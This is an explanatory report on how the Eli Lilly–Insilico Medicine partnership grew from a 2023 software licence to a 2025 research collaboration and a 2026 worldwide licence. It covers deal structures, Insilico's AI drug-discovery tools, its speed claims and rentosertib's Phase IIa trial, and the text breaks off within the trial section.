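# How the Eli Lilly–Insilico Medicine partnership grew from 2023 to 2026

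## The two companies and the three kinds of agreement

Eli Lilly is an American drugmaker, best known for the diabetes drug Mounjaro and the obesity drug Zepbound. Insilico Medicine is a much smaller company that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to design drugs and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Between 2023 and 2026 the two signed three publicly known agreements, each of a different type.

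| Date | Type of agreement | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Software licence | None published |
| 10 November 2025 | Research collaboration | Over $100 million |
| 29 March 2026 | Exclusive worldwide licence, with further joint research | $115 million upfront; up to about $2.75 billion in all, plus royalties |

Insilico Medicine, the seller, reported both values, one in *Insilico and Lilly enter a research and licensing collaboration* (2025) and the other, for the worldwide licence, in its 2026 announcement. The companies did not disclose the software licence when they signed it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly continues AI push, inking $100M-plus research pact with Insilico*.

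Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, said in an interview for *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration* that the relationship had moved "from tools to collaboration to assets". In the drug industry, an asset is a drug or drug candidate that a company can sell or license. His description simplifies slightly, because under the 2026 agreement Insilico also does new research on targets that Lilly picks. But the order is right, and it matters because a customer gets very different things from the three types of contract.

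### A large buyer and a small seller

Colonel Eli Lilly founded the company in Indianapolis in 1876, and it now sells medicines in about 90 countries. Eli Lilly's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists products beyond diabetes and obesity, including Verzenio for breast cancer and Kisunla for early Alzheimer's disease. Revenue in 2025 was $65.2 billion, according to edgar.tools' *ELI LILLY & Co*. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $24.4 billion, according to the company's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Mounjaro and Zepbound brought in 66% of that quarter's revenue, 张 reported in *礼来Q3营收同比增长39%大超预期* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

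Eli Lilly had about 12,000 people in research and development at the end of 2025 and spent $13.3 billion on that work during the year. Its discovery scientists identify, design and synthesise candidate molecules and measure their effects on a biological target, which is much the same work that Insilico sells. Lilly probably pays an outsider for more of this work partly because so many candidates fail. It rates the chance of any one candidate in discovery becoming a medicine as "extremely low", and the path from discovery to approval can take more than a decade, so it has reason to want many candidates. Lilly routinely buys them from others. In 2025 it recorded $2.9 billion of acquired in-process research and development, the accounting line for unapproved drugs that a company buys or licenses.

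Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in 2014 to offer an alternative to animal testing, using AI to analyse how compounds might affect cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech*. The company announces its deals from Cambridge, Massachusetts, but its listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, and its main Hong Kong office is in the Science Park in the New Territories. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that $16.9 million of the company's $18.6 million in long-term assets were in mainland China, while customers in the United States supplied 90% of its revenue.

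Nearly all of Insilico's revenue comes from drugs. In the first half of 2026, $103.1 million of its $106.3 million in revenue came from licensing out drugs it had designed for itself and from designing drugs with or for other companies. Software brought in $2.7 million. Work outside medicine, such as a project with Saudi Aramco on a material that captures carbon dioxide from the air, added $0.5 million. Software brings in so little that its main commercial use may be to introduce drugmakers to the company, though this is an inference and Insilico does not say so.

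Income from drug deals is irregular. Insilico Medicine's revenue rose from $30.1 million in 2022 to $85.8 million in 2024, then fell to $56.2 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and the company warns investors that it cannot clearly predict future revenue. It also has no approved drug to sell. Its most advanced candidate, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, entered Phase III (the large trials that normally precede approval) in China in July 2026. The $115 million upfront payment of March 2026 was about twice Insilico's 2025 revenue but less than 1% of what Lilly spent on research and development that year.

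### From a target to the first human trial

Drug discovery normally starts with a target, a protein or other molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease and that a drug can act on. Some targets are low-risk because existing drugs work through them. The evidence for others comes from genetic or tissue data, and they may turn out to have little to do with the disease.

Once they have a target, chemists look for a hit, a molecule that shows measurable activity against it. Hits are rarely usable as drugs. They may bind too weakly, act on other proteins as well, or leave the body too fast. Chemists therefore repeatedly change the structure and test the result to improve potency (how little of the drug is needed for an effect), selectivity (how far it leaves other proteins alone) and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and clears it). A version good enough to build on is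 called a lead. In lead optimisation, chemists refine the lead further, also considering safety and ease of manufacture, until the team chooses one molecule to take forward, called the preclinical candidate (PCC).

Insilico's main claim for its technology is that it shortens the time needed to reach a PCC. The company says it takes 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 4.5 years for traditional methods. Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus for its share listing, takes the 4.5-year figure from the research firm Frost & Sullivan. ISM0676, an experimental obesity pill that blocks the receptor for the gut hormone GIP, became a PCC 14 months after the project began, and Insilico's chemists made and tested fewer than 200 molecules in that time.

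These figures come from Insilico, the seller, and are not always consistent. According to the draft prospectus, rentosertib's programme went from the discovery of its target to a first human trial in 18 months. In *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*, the company says the same programme took about 18 months to reach a PCC and just under 30 to reach human trials. Either would be fast, but reaching a PCC quickly is not evidence that the drug will work in people, which is still unknown at that stage.

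After choosing a PCC, scientists run the safety studies that regulators require before anyone takes the drug. They give the drug to animals to look for toxic effects and to help set a starting dose, and they work out how to manufacture it reliably. The company then files an investigational new drug application, or IND, to ask a regulator for permission to begin human trials. Phase I trials test safety and dose in a small group, Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in many more patients.

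The three types of agreement bring the customer in at different points on this path:

- A software licence can be useful at any stage from the choice of target to the PCC, because the customer's own scientists decide what to run.
- A research collaboration usually brings the customer in at the start, when it names a target. It gets a molecule back at or near the PCC.
- An exclusive licence begins once a drug exists. Stemline Therapeutics, a cancer drug company, licensed one from Insilico in December 2024 that was still preclinical. Exelixis, another cancer specialist, licensed ISM3091 in September 2023, a month after its first human trial had started. Lilly's 2026 licence covers preclinical drugs.

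### Who does the work, and who pays when it fails

Under a software licence, the customer does its own drug discovery work using Insilico's programs. Insilico rents out Pharma.AI, its suite of drug discovery software, usually for a year at a time. In the draft prospectus, Insilico listed annual prices of up to $200,000 for programs it hosts and up to $525,000 for programs that run on the customer's private cloud. The private-cloud version presumably appeals to drugmakers because it keeps data on their targets and molecules on systems they control.

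The customer chooses its own targets. The draft describes subscription fees for software but no milestones or royalties, which suggests that the customer keeps whatever it designs, though the draft contains no explicit statement of this. If the molecules fail, the customer alone bears the loss. It also gets no rights to any drug in Insilico's own pipeline.

In a research collaboration, Insilico's scientists do most of the early work. The French drugmaker Sanofi signed one in October 2022 for up to six targets. Sanofi proposes the targets. Insilico can rule out a list of targets in advance, including those it is pursuing itself, but it does not approve each proposal, because that would require Sanofi to reveal commercially sensitive plans. Insilico's scientists then carry out the research plan and report the results. Sanofi decides which compounds go into clinical development and has exclusive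 control of their trials and sales.

These contracts tend to favour the customer on ownership. Insilico said in its draft prospectus that it did not have exclusive ownership of the rights in such projects, and in its 2026 interim results it described collaborations in which it retains none. If a project fails, the customer loses the fees it has paid and Insilico loses the later payments it was hoping for.

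The split can vary a lot, even within one contract. Under a 2021 agreement with Insilico, the Chinese drugmaker Fosun pays a fee to start each of up to four discovery programmes and can then take over a programme at the PCC stage for $1.5 million. For a separate cancer drug in the same agreement, the two companies equally split research costs through Phase I, as well as profits and losses.

Under an exclusive licence, the customer comes in after Insilico has chosen the target, designed the molecule and paid for the failed attempts. The customer then chooses from the remaining molecules. Exelixis, for example, took over the worldwide development, manufacture and sale of ISM3091. Its licence also covered any other compound that Insilico controlled against the same target, so Insilico cannot license a similar compound to a competitor.

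Under a licence, Insilico can keep the patents, but if the licence is exclusive and worldwide, only the customer may use them to develop and sell the drug. The customer normally pays for development from then on and bears most of the risk. Exelixis, for example, cannot get its $80 million upfront payment back if the drug fails. Insilico's risk is that the customer loses interest, so its contract with Exelixis requires Exelixis to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to win approval and sell the drug in several major markets, though that wording leaves plenty of room for argument. Some licences also have Insilico keep working on the drug for a while. Under its December 2023 licence with Stemline, Insilico carries out part of the remaining preclinical work and Stemline reimburses half the cost, up to a cap.

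### Upfront payments, milestones and royalties

An upfront payment is owed once the deal is signed, whatever later happens to the drug. A milestone payment is owed only if the drug reaches a stated point in development, approval or sales. A royalty is a percentage of sales, and in a tiered royalty that percentage changes as sales grow. The headline value of a deal, the "up to" figure in an announcement, is the most it could pay if the drug met every milestone.

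Here is an invented example, probabilities included, for a licence to a single preclinical drug.

| Event | Payment | Chance that it happens | Payment × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $10 million | 100% | $10.0 million |
| First human trial | $5 million | 60% | $3.0 million |
| Start of Phase III | $15 million | 20% | $3.0 million |
| Approval | $30 million | 10% | $3.0 million |
| Yearly sales pass $1 billion | $140 million | 2% | $2.8 million |
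| Total | $200 million | | $21.8 million |

The headline value is $200 million. If the drug fails in Phase II, the seller receives $15 million. Weighting each payment by its probability gives about $22 million before royalties, nearly half of it from the upfront payment. The royalty, also invented, is 5% on the first $500 million of yearly sales and 8% on anything above that. A year with $800 million of sales would earn the seller $25 million plus $24 million, or $49 million, even though the largest milestone would not yet be due.

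Insilico's actual contracts are structured similarly. The Exelixis licence could pay $955 million before royalties: $80 million upfront, up to $100 million for development and up to $775 million for sales. Insilico had received $90 million by November 2024. The Sanofi collaboration could pay about $1.2 billion if Sanofi used all six targets and each met every milestone. Insilico's revenue from it in 2022 and 2023 totalled $12.5 million, equal to the upfront payment for the first three targets.

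The two published values for Lilly's agreements cover different payments. Fierce Biotech reported that the November 2025 figure of "over $100 million" includes upfront, milestone and royalty payments. The $2.75 billion that Insilico Medicine announced in March 2026 covers only the upfront payment and milestones, with royalties on top. Dividing one number by the other is therefore a poor way to measure how much the relationship grew.

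## 2023: Lilly licenses the Pharma.AI software

### What the companies have disclosed

Little is public about the first agreement. When Insilico Medicine announced the research collaboration in November 2025, it said the partnership began with an "AI-based software licensing agreement in 2023", and Zhavoronkov called Lilly "a valued user of our Pharma.AI software suite". He also gave the year as 2023 in his 2026 interview for *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*.

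Lilly licensed the software to support its internal discovery work, according to Labmate Online's *Insilico Medicine announces alliance with Eli Lilly* (2025). An article carried by HEAL Security, a cybersecurity website, dates the agreement to late 2023.

The business blogger Sramana Mitra listed Lilly and Novo Nordisk among Insilico's customers in a post online by the end of September 2025, but did not specify what Lilly had bought. The November 2025 announcement seems to be the first time either company publicly described the licence.

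The companies have not announced which programs Lilly licensed, how many of its scientists could use them, what it paid, how long the contract ran or whether Lilly renewed it. Zhavoronkov said that Lilly "has been" a valued user, which suggests that Lilly was still using the software in late 2025 or had been until recently. Insilico's subscriptions normally last one year, so Lilly would have either renewed or signed an unusually long contract.

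### A possible trace in Insilico's accounts

In its May 2025 draft prospectus, Insilico Medicine listed an unnamed US drugmaker, "Customer A", among its five largest customers for 2023. Insilico reported $1.0 million of revenue from Customer A that year for an "AI based software license" and put the drugmaker's market value at $734.61 billion. Lilly was the only American drugmaker worth close to that much in the spring of 2025, so Customer A is probably Lilly, although neither company has confirmed it.

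The length of Insilico's relationship with Customer A doesn't fit well with Lilly's 2023 agreement. Insilico listed it as two years, but in the same table listed one year for Exelixis, which signed its licence in September 2023. By that count, Insilico's dealings with Customer A began in 2022 or earlier. Lilly may have tried the software before signing the agreement, but this is a guess.

If Customer A is Lilly, the licence was a large source of software revenue for Insilico but a tiny expense for Lilly. Insilico earned $3.4 million in software revenue from 50 subscribers in 2023. Customer A paid about 30% of that, and the other 49 paid an average of about $48,000 each.

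The $1.0 million was also well above Insilico's usual prices. In an earlier draft prospectus, from March 2024, Insilico listed maximum annual charges of $150,000 for software it hosted and $500,000 for Chemistry42 installed on the customer's side. Customer A may have bought two or more years at once, or more than one installation. It was not among Insilico's five largest customers in 2024, so Insilico earned no more than $651,000 from it that year. That would fit a multi-year licence booked in full in 2023, a cheaper renewal, or no renewal equally well.

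### What a subscription normally included

Insilico's standard terms are only a rough guide to Lilly's, because large customers can negotiate. Customer A had 60 days to pay instead of the standard 30.

With the hosted version, the customer's scientists log in through a web browser and the calculations run on Insilico's cloud. Customers ordered only the components they wanted, and Insilico said in the 2024 draft that it did not reserve any components or functions for its own use. Since 2021, Insilico has also installed Chemistry42 on computers or a private cloud that the customer controls, and by 2025 it offered PandaOmics on private clouds too.

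The price depended on the number of user accounts and sites, among other things, and universities and other non-profits could get a different rate. Fees were fixed and non-refundable. Either side could end the contract if the other became insolvent or seriously broke the terms. Insilico kept all intellectual property in the platform.

Insilico Medicine reported in its 2025 results that 13 of the world's 20 largest pharmaceutical companies used its software, so the Pharma.AI licence alone probably gave Lilly little advantage over its competitors.

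### PandaOmics: choosing a target

PandaOmics, which Insilico began developing in 2014, is a program for choosing targets. It belongs to Biology42, the biology part of Pharma.AI. A scientist starts with a disease, and the program draws on omics and text data about it. Omics data are measurements of thousands of genes or proteins at once, often in samples from both patients and healthy people. The text data include research papers, clinical trial records and grant applications.

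The program scores each gene in several ways for its likely connection to the disease:

- An expression score depends on how the gene's activity differs between diseased and healthy tissue.
- Network scores are higher for a gene whose protein interacts with proteins already linked to the disease.
- Causal inference is an attempt to separate genes that drive the disease from genes whose activity changes because of it. Blocking a mere consequence of the disease may do nothing for the patient.
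- Matrix factorisation predicts missing links between genes and diseases from the pattern of known links, much as an online shop guesses what a customer might buy from the purchases of similar customers.

The scientist chooses which scores to combine, then applies filters such as protein family, novelty as a target, whether a small molecule or an antibody could reach the protein, and whether it has a published crystal structure (the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms). The result is a ranked list of targets. By early 2024, users outside China could also ask the database questions in plain language through ChatPandaGPT, a chatbot built on the language model behind ChatGPT.

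Insilico's main evidence for PandaOmics is rentosertib, its drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). According to the company's 2024 draft, its scientists searched for a target using omics data from patients' tissue and a setting for novel kinases with a probable causal role. Kinases are enzymes that change the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, and chemists have long experience of blocking them. A kinase called TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates. Researchers had already linked TNIK to several signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, but according to Insilico nobody had studied it as a target in IPF.

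The best test of a target is whether a drug against it helps patients. Insilico Medicine reported that in a mid-stage trial in China, lung function improved more at higher doses, and patients who took 60 mg once a day improved the most. This is good evidence for TNIK as a target but much weaker evidence for PandaOmics in general. We can't tell how often the program is right without knowing how many other highly ranked proteins Insilico tested and dropped. People also did part of the selection by deciding to look for a kinase. That ruled out most of the possible answers, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and only about 500 kinases.

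### Chemistry42: designing a molecule

Chemistry42 is for the next step, finding a molecule that acts on the target, whether the target came from PandaOmics or elsewhere. In early 2024, Chemistry42 consisted of four programs.

| Program | What a chemist uses it for |
|---|---|
| Generative Chemistry | Designing new molecules for a target |
| Golden Cubes | Predicting which unintended proteins, especially kinases, a molecule would also act on |
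| ADMET Predictors | Predicting how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a molecule, and whether it is toxic |
| Alchemistry | Calculating from physics how tightly a molecule binds, to decide which ones to make first |

If the target protein's structure is known, the chemist supplies it to Generative Chemistry, which designs molecules to fit a pocket in the protein. If the structure is unknown, the chemist can supply a ligand, a molecule already known to bind to the target, and the program looks for new molecules with similar key features.

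Generative Chemistry then runs in a loop. The generative module, a set of AI models, produces molecular structures. The reward module scores each structure on criteria such as how well it should bind and whether its physical and chemical properties suit a drug. The generative module uses the scores to adjust, so that its next structures tend to score better. A chemist who already has molecules in mind can use the reward module alone to rank them.

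Every score in this loop is a prediction. If a scoring model gives some type of molecule scores that are too high, the loop can drift towards that type and produce many structures that score well but fail in laboratory tests. Chemists therefore have to make and test some of the molecules between rounds.

Rentosertib is again the case that Insilico has described most fully. Insilico's chemists started from published crystal structures of TNIK bound to inhibitors. They selected generated compounds for novelty, ease of synthesis and drug-like properties, tested them against the enzyme, and then improved the best ones, mainly in how the body would handle them. Insilico reported that the resulting compound bound TNIK more tightly than NCB-0846, an earlier inhibitor made by other researchers.

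The company then tested the compound in several further steps:

- In lung cells, including cells from patients with IPF, it suppressed changes that lead to scarring. Reducing the amount of TNIK by genetic means had similar effects on gene activity, which suggests that the compound works by blocking TNIK and not through some side effect.
- In mice with chemically damaged lungs, it reduced the scarred area.
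- In mice and dogs, studies of 4 and 13 weeks identified doses that caused no observed harm.
- In two Phase I trials, with 78 healthy volunteers in New Zealand and 48 in China, it was generally well tolerated.

Insilico's scientists published results from this work in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024. The tests are good evidence about the molecule but tell us less about Chemistry42, because they include no comparison with chemists who worked on TNIK without it. Insilico's chemists also had known inhibitors to start from and made many of the decisions themselves. Insilico says it has used Chemistry42 to generate compounds for all its drug programmes, so the company at least finds the software useful enough to rely on.

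### inClinico: predicting a trial's outcome

inClinico estimates the probability that a drug will move from one phase of trials to the next. Insilico began work on it in 2016, put it on sale in November 2022 and focused it on Phase II trials.

inClinico computes separate scores for the choice of target, the structure of the drug, the design of the trial and the patient eligibility rules, then combines them into one probability. The target score includes PandaOmics' estimate of how closely the target is associated with the disease, and the drug score includes Chemistry42's predictions about absorption and toxicity. A company can also use the separate scores to look for a weak point in a trial's design while there is still time to change it.

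In one of two tests that Insilico Medicine has described, an internal study, its staff trained inClinico on public trial results from before 2021 and tested it on trials that reported between January and September 2021. The program's AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, was 0.86. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of drugs, one that went on to Phase III and one that did not, inClinico would give the higher probability to the successful drug about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

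That is a strong result, but Insilico calls the test prospective without saying whether it recorded its predictions before the trial results came out. Moving to Phase III is also an imperfect measure of whether a drug works, because companies also drop drugs for lack of money or because a competitor is ahead.

The other test was stricter but very small. In 2019 a global drugmaker, which Insilico does not name, asked for predictions of seven outcomes in six of its own Phase II trials. The trials were still running, so nobody could have known the answers. inClinico got five of the seven right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 23% of the time (29 chances in 128), so the result could reflect skill or luck. Because most drugs fail in Phase II, a forecaster who predicted failure every time might also have done well.

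### How the software had changed by 2026

Insilico has rebuilt much of Pharma.AI since 2023. It is not public whether Lilly's licence covered any of the newer versions.

The biggest change in the chemistry software was Nach01, a foundation model, meaning a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Insilico Medicine described it in May 2025 as the core of Chemistry42. It had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its training data included molecules, proteins and scientific text. Customers could train it further on their own data. This could matter a lot to a company like Lilly, which has decades of unpublished measurements that no outside supplier could train on.

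Insilico reported that, after further training, Nach01 predicted a correct way to synthesise 95% of molecules. It also reported that Nach01 gave its best in-house results for 65% of the properties tested in predicting how the body handles a drug. Insilico listed these figures without describing the test molecules, so it is hard to know how well Nach01 would work on the unusual structures that drugmakers care about most.

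By August 2026, Insilico Medicine had a successor, Nach01 MMAI, which it said it had trained on 14 million pairs of molecules and 1 million examples of a molecule in its protein surroundings. A chemist can ask the model in words to improve several properties of a molecule at once. Insilico claimed a fivefold improvement over earlier models but did not say what it had measured. In a smaller upgrade that may be more useful day to day, the programs that predict a molecule's properties now show indicators of confidence and uncertainty, so a chemist can tell a firm prediction from a guess.

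Omics data once came mostly from whole pieces of tissue, which blend the signals of many kinds of cell. The 2026 version of PandaOmics has more than 1,400 datasets from cells measured one at a time, across more than 100 diseases, so a scientist can find the type of cell in which a gene behaves abnormally. Insilico also added reports that combine the genetics, safety, patents and competition for a possible target, and PandaClaw, an AI agent that runs analyses on request. Insilico described no upgrade to inClinico for the first half of 2026.

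In the second quarter of 2026, Insilico also launched Chemistry42+, which turns a request in ordinary language into a series of chemistry calculations. A chemist might ask it to find activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different potency. Chemistry42+ also works inside tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for general AI models to call outside programs. Insilico was building similar connectors for PandaOmics and its protein design software, along with "skills", tested procedures that an AI agent can reuse.

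With these connectors, a drugmaker's own AI agents could run Insilico's programs as one step in a longer job, and its scientists would not need to open Insilico's website. Insilico has also integrated Nach01 with Microsoft Discovery, Microsoft's platform for scientific research. For customers that want to keep everything on their own computers, Insilico and Liquid AI trained a smaller model with 2.6 billion parameters. On some chemistry tasks it scored up to ten times better than it did before that training, but this is a weak baseline because the original was a general model with no special training in chemistry.

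### A hypothetical project at Lilly

Suppose that in early 2024 a chemist at Lilly wanted a pill to block a kinase involved in an inflammatory disease. This example and its numbers are invented, and Lilly may never have licensed the programs used in it.

Lilly's biologists have already chosen the kinase. The chemist has a crystal structure from Lilly's own laboratory, with a weak inhibitor sitting in the protein's pocket. She loads it into Generative Chemistry on Lilly's private cloud, so that Insilico never sees the target. She then decides how much each property should count towards a molecule's score: 60% for binding, 20% for stability in the liver and 20% for ease of synthesis. (A weighted average is the simplest possible rule, and the real software may use a more complicated one.)

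After many rounds, the program has generated 20,000 structures. She keeps the 40 that score best and look sensible to her. Golden Cubes predicts that 12 of them would also block other kinases, so she drops those. She uses Alchemistry to rank the remaining 28 by binding strength and asks Lilly's laboratory to make the top 15.

In laboratory tests, Molecule A binds best, as predicted, but liver enzymes destroy it within minutes. She replaces the predictions with the measured values and raises the weight on stability from 20% to 40%, lowering the weight on binding by the same amount.

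| Molecule | Binding | Stability | Ease of synthesis | Score with first weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Molecule B now ranks first, and she bases the next set of designs on it. After several such cycles, she may have a preclinical candidate, or she may find that the kinase has little to do with the disease. Either way, Insilico receives only its subscription fee.

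Lilly would presumably own the molecules, but it is less clear who would own a model that Lilly had trained further on its own data. In its standard terms, Insilico reserves all rights "in or related to" the platform. That wording is broad, so a careful customer would want its contract to specify who owns such a model.

### What the licence left out

A Pharma.AI subscriber gets Insilico's software but cannot put Insilico's scientists to work on its own problem. Insilico had 289 research and development scientists in early 2024, according to the company, and the people who designed rentosertib knew from experience which of the software's suggestions to ignore. In 2026 Insilico said that Pharma.AI stands out for its integration with the company's biology and chemistry teams, whose results are used to improve the models. Subscribers benefit from those improvements.

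Subscribers also don't get to use the automated laboratory that Insilico opened in Suzhou, China, in December 2022, where robots handle samples and machines sequence genes. Insilico counts the laboratory as part of Biology42, but the subscriptions it describes cover only hosted or installed software. Lilly would have little need for the laboratory, since it has large ones of its own, and Insilico itself pays contractors for much of its laboratory work. Insilico reported in the 2025 draft that it bought $15.6 million of chemical synthesis, preclinical testing and manufacturing from one contractor, WuXi AppTec, in 2023.

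Insilico's unpublished targets are a bigger omission. In July 2026, for instance, Insilico chose a preclinical candidate for pain that acts on a protein it found with PandaOmics and calls only "Target Z". A subscriber who ran PandaOmics on pain might well see the same protein high on the list, but couldn't know that Insilico had picked it, tested it and designed a drug against it.

The licence also did not cover Insilico's drugs, which were worth far more than the software. In 2023, Exelixis agreed to pay 80 times as much upfront for a single Insilico drug as Customer A's software licence brought in that year.

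## November and December 2025: the research collaboration and Insilico's share listing

### The terms

On 10 November 2025, Insilico Medicine announced that it would generate, design and optimise compounds for Lilly against targets defined in their agreement. Lilly would contribute its knowledge of diseases and drug development. Insilico could receive more than $100 million from an upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties on sales of any resulting drugs.

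Insilico and WSGR, the law firm that advised it, both included royalties in that total. Their account is safer to rely on than some of the press coverage, which was less precise. For example, the subheading of BioPharma Boardroom's *Insilico Deepens Partnership with Eli Lilly to Advance AI-Designed Therapeutics* (2025) was "deal valued at over $100 million with potential milestones and royalties", which a reader could easily take to mean $100 million before any milestones or royalties.

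The total is hard to interpret because it includes royalties, which usually have no ceiling. Insilico must have either assumed some level of sales or used "over $100 million" as a loose minimum for a successful drug, and it did not say which.

The companies also kept most of the other terms private:

- the size of the upfront payment, and what has to happen for each milestone to fall due
- the number of targets, and which company chooses them
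- the diseases
- who owns the compounds, the patents and the data
- how long the work lasts, and whether Insilico may pursue the same targets for anyone else.

Lilly probably owns, or at least controls, the results. Insilico would earn royalties on the drugs, which implies that Lilly would sell them, and Insilico usually gives up ownership in this type of contract.

Insilico's older collaborations give some idea of the scale of Lilly's agreement. In its *申請版本*, the Chinese-language listing application filed in November 2025, Insilico said that Sanofi could owe up to $200.5 million in milestones for each target. Fosun owes only $3.0 million in milestones for each discovery programme that it takes over. Lilly's $100 million would not cover the maximum milestones for one target on Sanofi's terms, but it would cover those for more than a dozen programmes on Fosun's. The agreement could therefore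 be a small deal on generous terms or a broad one on cheap terms. Either way, its total is less than a tenth of the roughly $1.2 billion that Sanofi could pay.

### What changed from the software licence

Lilly could now have Insilico's staff work on Lilly's own research problems. Insilico had 247 research and development scientists at the time, 110 working on AI drug discovery projects and 137 on developing its pipeline. Some of the core team had previously worked at Lilly, which may have made the collaboration easier.

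Insilico also had to get its designs made and tested. It did not say how much of this work would be done in its own automated laboratory, at contractors or at Lilly.

Lilly probably didn't turn to Insilico for lack of software or computing power. According to Fierce Biotech, Lilly had announced a new supercomputer with the chipmaker Nvidia in late October 2025, to train models on its own experimental results. It also ran TuneLab, a platform where young biotechnology companies can use Lilly's models in return for data to train them further. Lilly might still have hired Insilico to get more projects done at once, or to see how an outside team performs on a target that its own chemists know well, though both motives are guesses.

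The collaboration also changed how Lilly pays Insilico. Part of Insilico's income from it depends on how far the compounds advance, so Insilico shares some of the risk of failure.

However, if a milestone payment falls due when Insilico nominates a preclinical candidate (PCC), Insilico has a reason to nominate one too early. Sanofi's contract guards against this by requiring Insilico to report data showing that a compound meets criteria set in advance. Lilly presumably wanted a similar requirement.

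The collaboration also required Lilly to tell Insilico's scientists its targets, which a customer running the software privately can keep secret. Those scientists may also have been working on projects for Lilly's competitors, since Insilico had 61 drug discovery customers in the first half of 2025. Confidentiality clauses normally restrict how scientists use what they learn on a project, but they would still remember what worked.

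In its August 2026 interim report, Insilico Medicine said that its Pharma.AI software takes in data from the company's "strategic collaborations" and improves as a result. If that includes Lilly's projects, other customers could benefit indirectly from experiments that Lilly paid for. Lilly may have negotiated an exception, and would have had good reason to ask for one because it trains its own models.

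### How fast Insilico finds drug candidates

A customer buying molecules would care most about how often, how quickly and how cheaply Insilico reaches a preclinical candidate (PCC). In its November 2025 announcement, Insilico reported that it had produced 20 PCCs from 2021 to 2024, taking an average of 12 to 18 months for each and making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

For years, Insilico has repeated the figure of 12 to 18 months, but it has varied both the starting point and the conventional figure it uses for comparison.

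| Insilico document | Start of the clock | Insilico's time to PCC | Conventional time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the Lilly deal, November 2025 | Start of the project | 12–18 months | 3–6 years |
| Listing application, November 2025 | Discovery of the target | 12–18 months | 4.5 years |
| Same application, later passage | "Discovery stage" | Within 12 months | About 3–6 years |
| Interim report, August 2026 | Discovery of the target | 12–18 months | 4.5 years |

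The two conventional figures may come from the same data, because 4.5 years is the midpoint of three to six. Insilico attributed the range to the research firm Frost & Sullivan, which analysed timings from leading contract research organisations, companies that do laboratory work for drugmakers. Compared with the 4.5-year figure, Insilico is 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Compared with the range, it could be from twice as fast (18 months against three years) to six times as fast (12 months against six years).

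The starting point matters more because finding a target and gathering evidence for it can take years, while a project on a well-known target can begin with the chemistry. The figure of 12 to 18 months can be right for both starting points only if Insilico's projects begin with the search for a target, or if that search takes very little time. For Lilly, the useful figure is the time from the start of a project, since the agreement defines the targets.

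The average also leaves out projects that failed. In a hypothetical example, a company starts ten projects. Five reach a PCC after 15 months each, and the company drops the other five after 12 months each. It can truthfully report an average of 15 months, but it has spent 135 months of project time, or 27 months per candidate. Insilico has not published how many projects it dropped. The conventional figures may well leave out dropped projects too. If so, the comparison is fair unless Insilico drops projects more often than other companies do.

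The choice of targets could also explain part of the speed. Insilico's pipeline includes programmes against the GLP-1 receptor, KRAS and PRMT5, which many other companies have worked on. Chemists who start on such a target can study published inhibitors and protein structures, and they already know which approaches failed. A fair test would compare Insilico with a conventional team working on the same target at the same time, but no such test is public.

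The number of molecules is in some ways better evidence for the software. At 60 to 200 per programme, Insilico would have made between 1,200 and 4,000 molecules for all 20 candidates, while conventional chemists often make thousands for a single candidate. With poor predictions, Insilico's chemists would have needed to make more molecules, whatever date they chose as the start of the project. But choosing well-known targets also helps keep the number low, and Insilico did not explain what it counts as a molecule "synthesized and tested".

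Each company also decides for itself when a molecule is good enough to be a PCC. A regulator's permission to begin human trials is a harder test, and by November 2025 ten of Insilico's more than 20 candidates had received it. This shows that Insilico could repeatedly produce molecules that regulators considered safe enough to try in people. It does not mean that the success rate was one half, because some of the other candidates were too new to have applied. The number of PCCs grew to 28 by March 2026, according to the annual results from Insilico Medicine (2026), and to 33 by August.

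Lilly could judge all this better than an outsider. It knew how long its own projects took and how many molecules they used, and its chemists had used some of Insilico's software. It could also have asked to see Insilico's dropped projects before signing, as buyers in the industry often do.

### The rentosertib trial

At the end of 2025, rentosertib was Insilico's only drug with Phase II results. Insilico finished the drug's Phase IIa trial in China in August 2024 and published the full results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, so Lilly could read them before it signed the research collaboration. Insilico presented them again at a conference in Chicago that began three days after it announced the deal, according to Insilico Medicine's *Meet us at PFF Summit 2025* (2025).

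The trial's investigators randomly assigned 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) to a placebo or to one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

| Group | Patients | Patients with at least one adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
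| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |

The trial's main purpose was to test safety. The rates of adverse events, meaning any medical problems during the trial whether or not the drug caused them, were similar across the groups. Serious events that the investigators linked to treatment were uncommon. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop taking the drug. With 18 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a side effect that occurs in one patient in 50. The liver problems deserve attention in a larger trial, since patients would take the drug for years.

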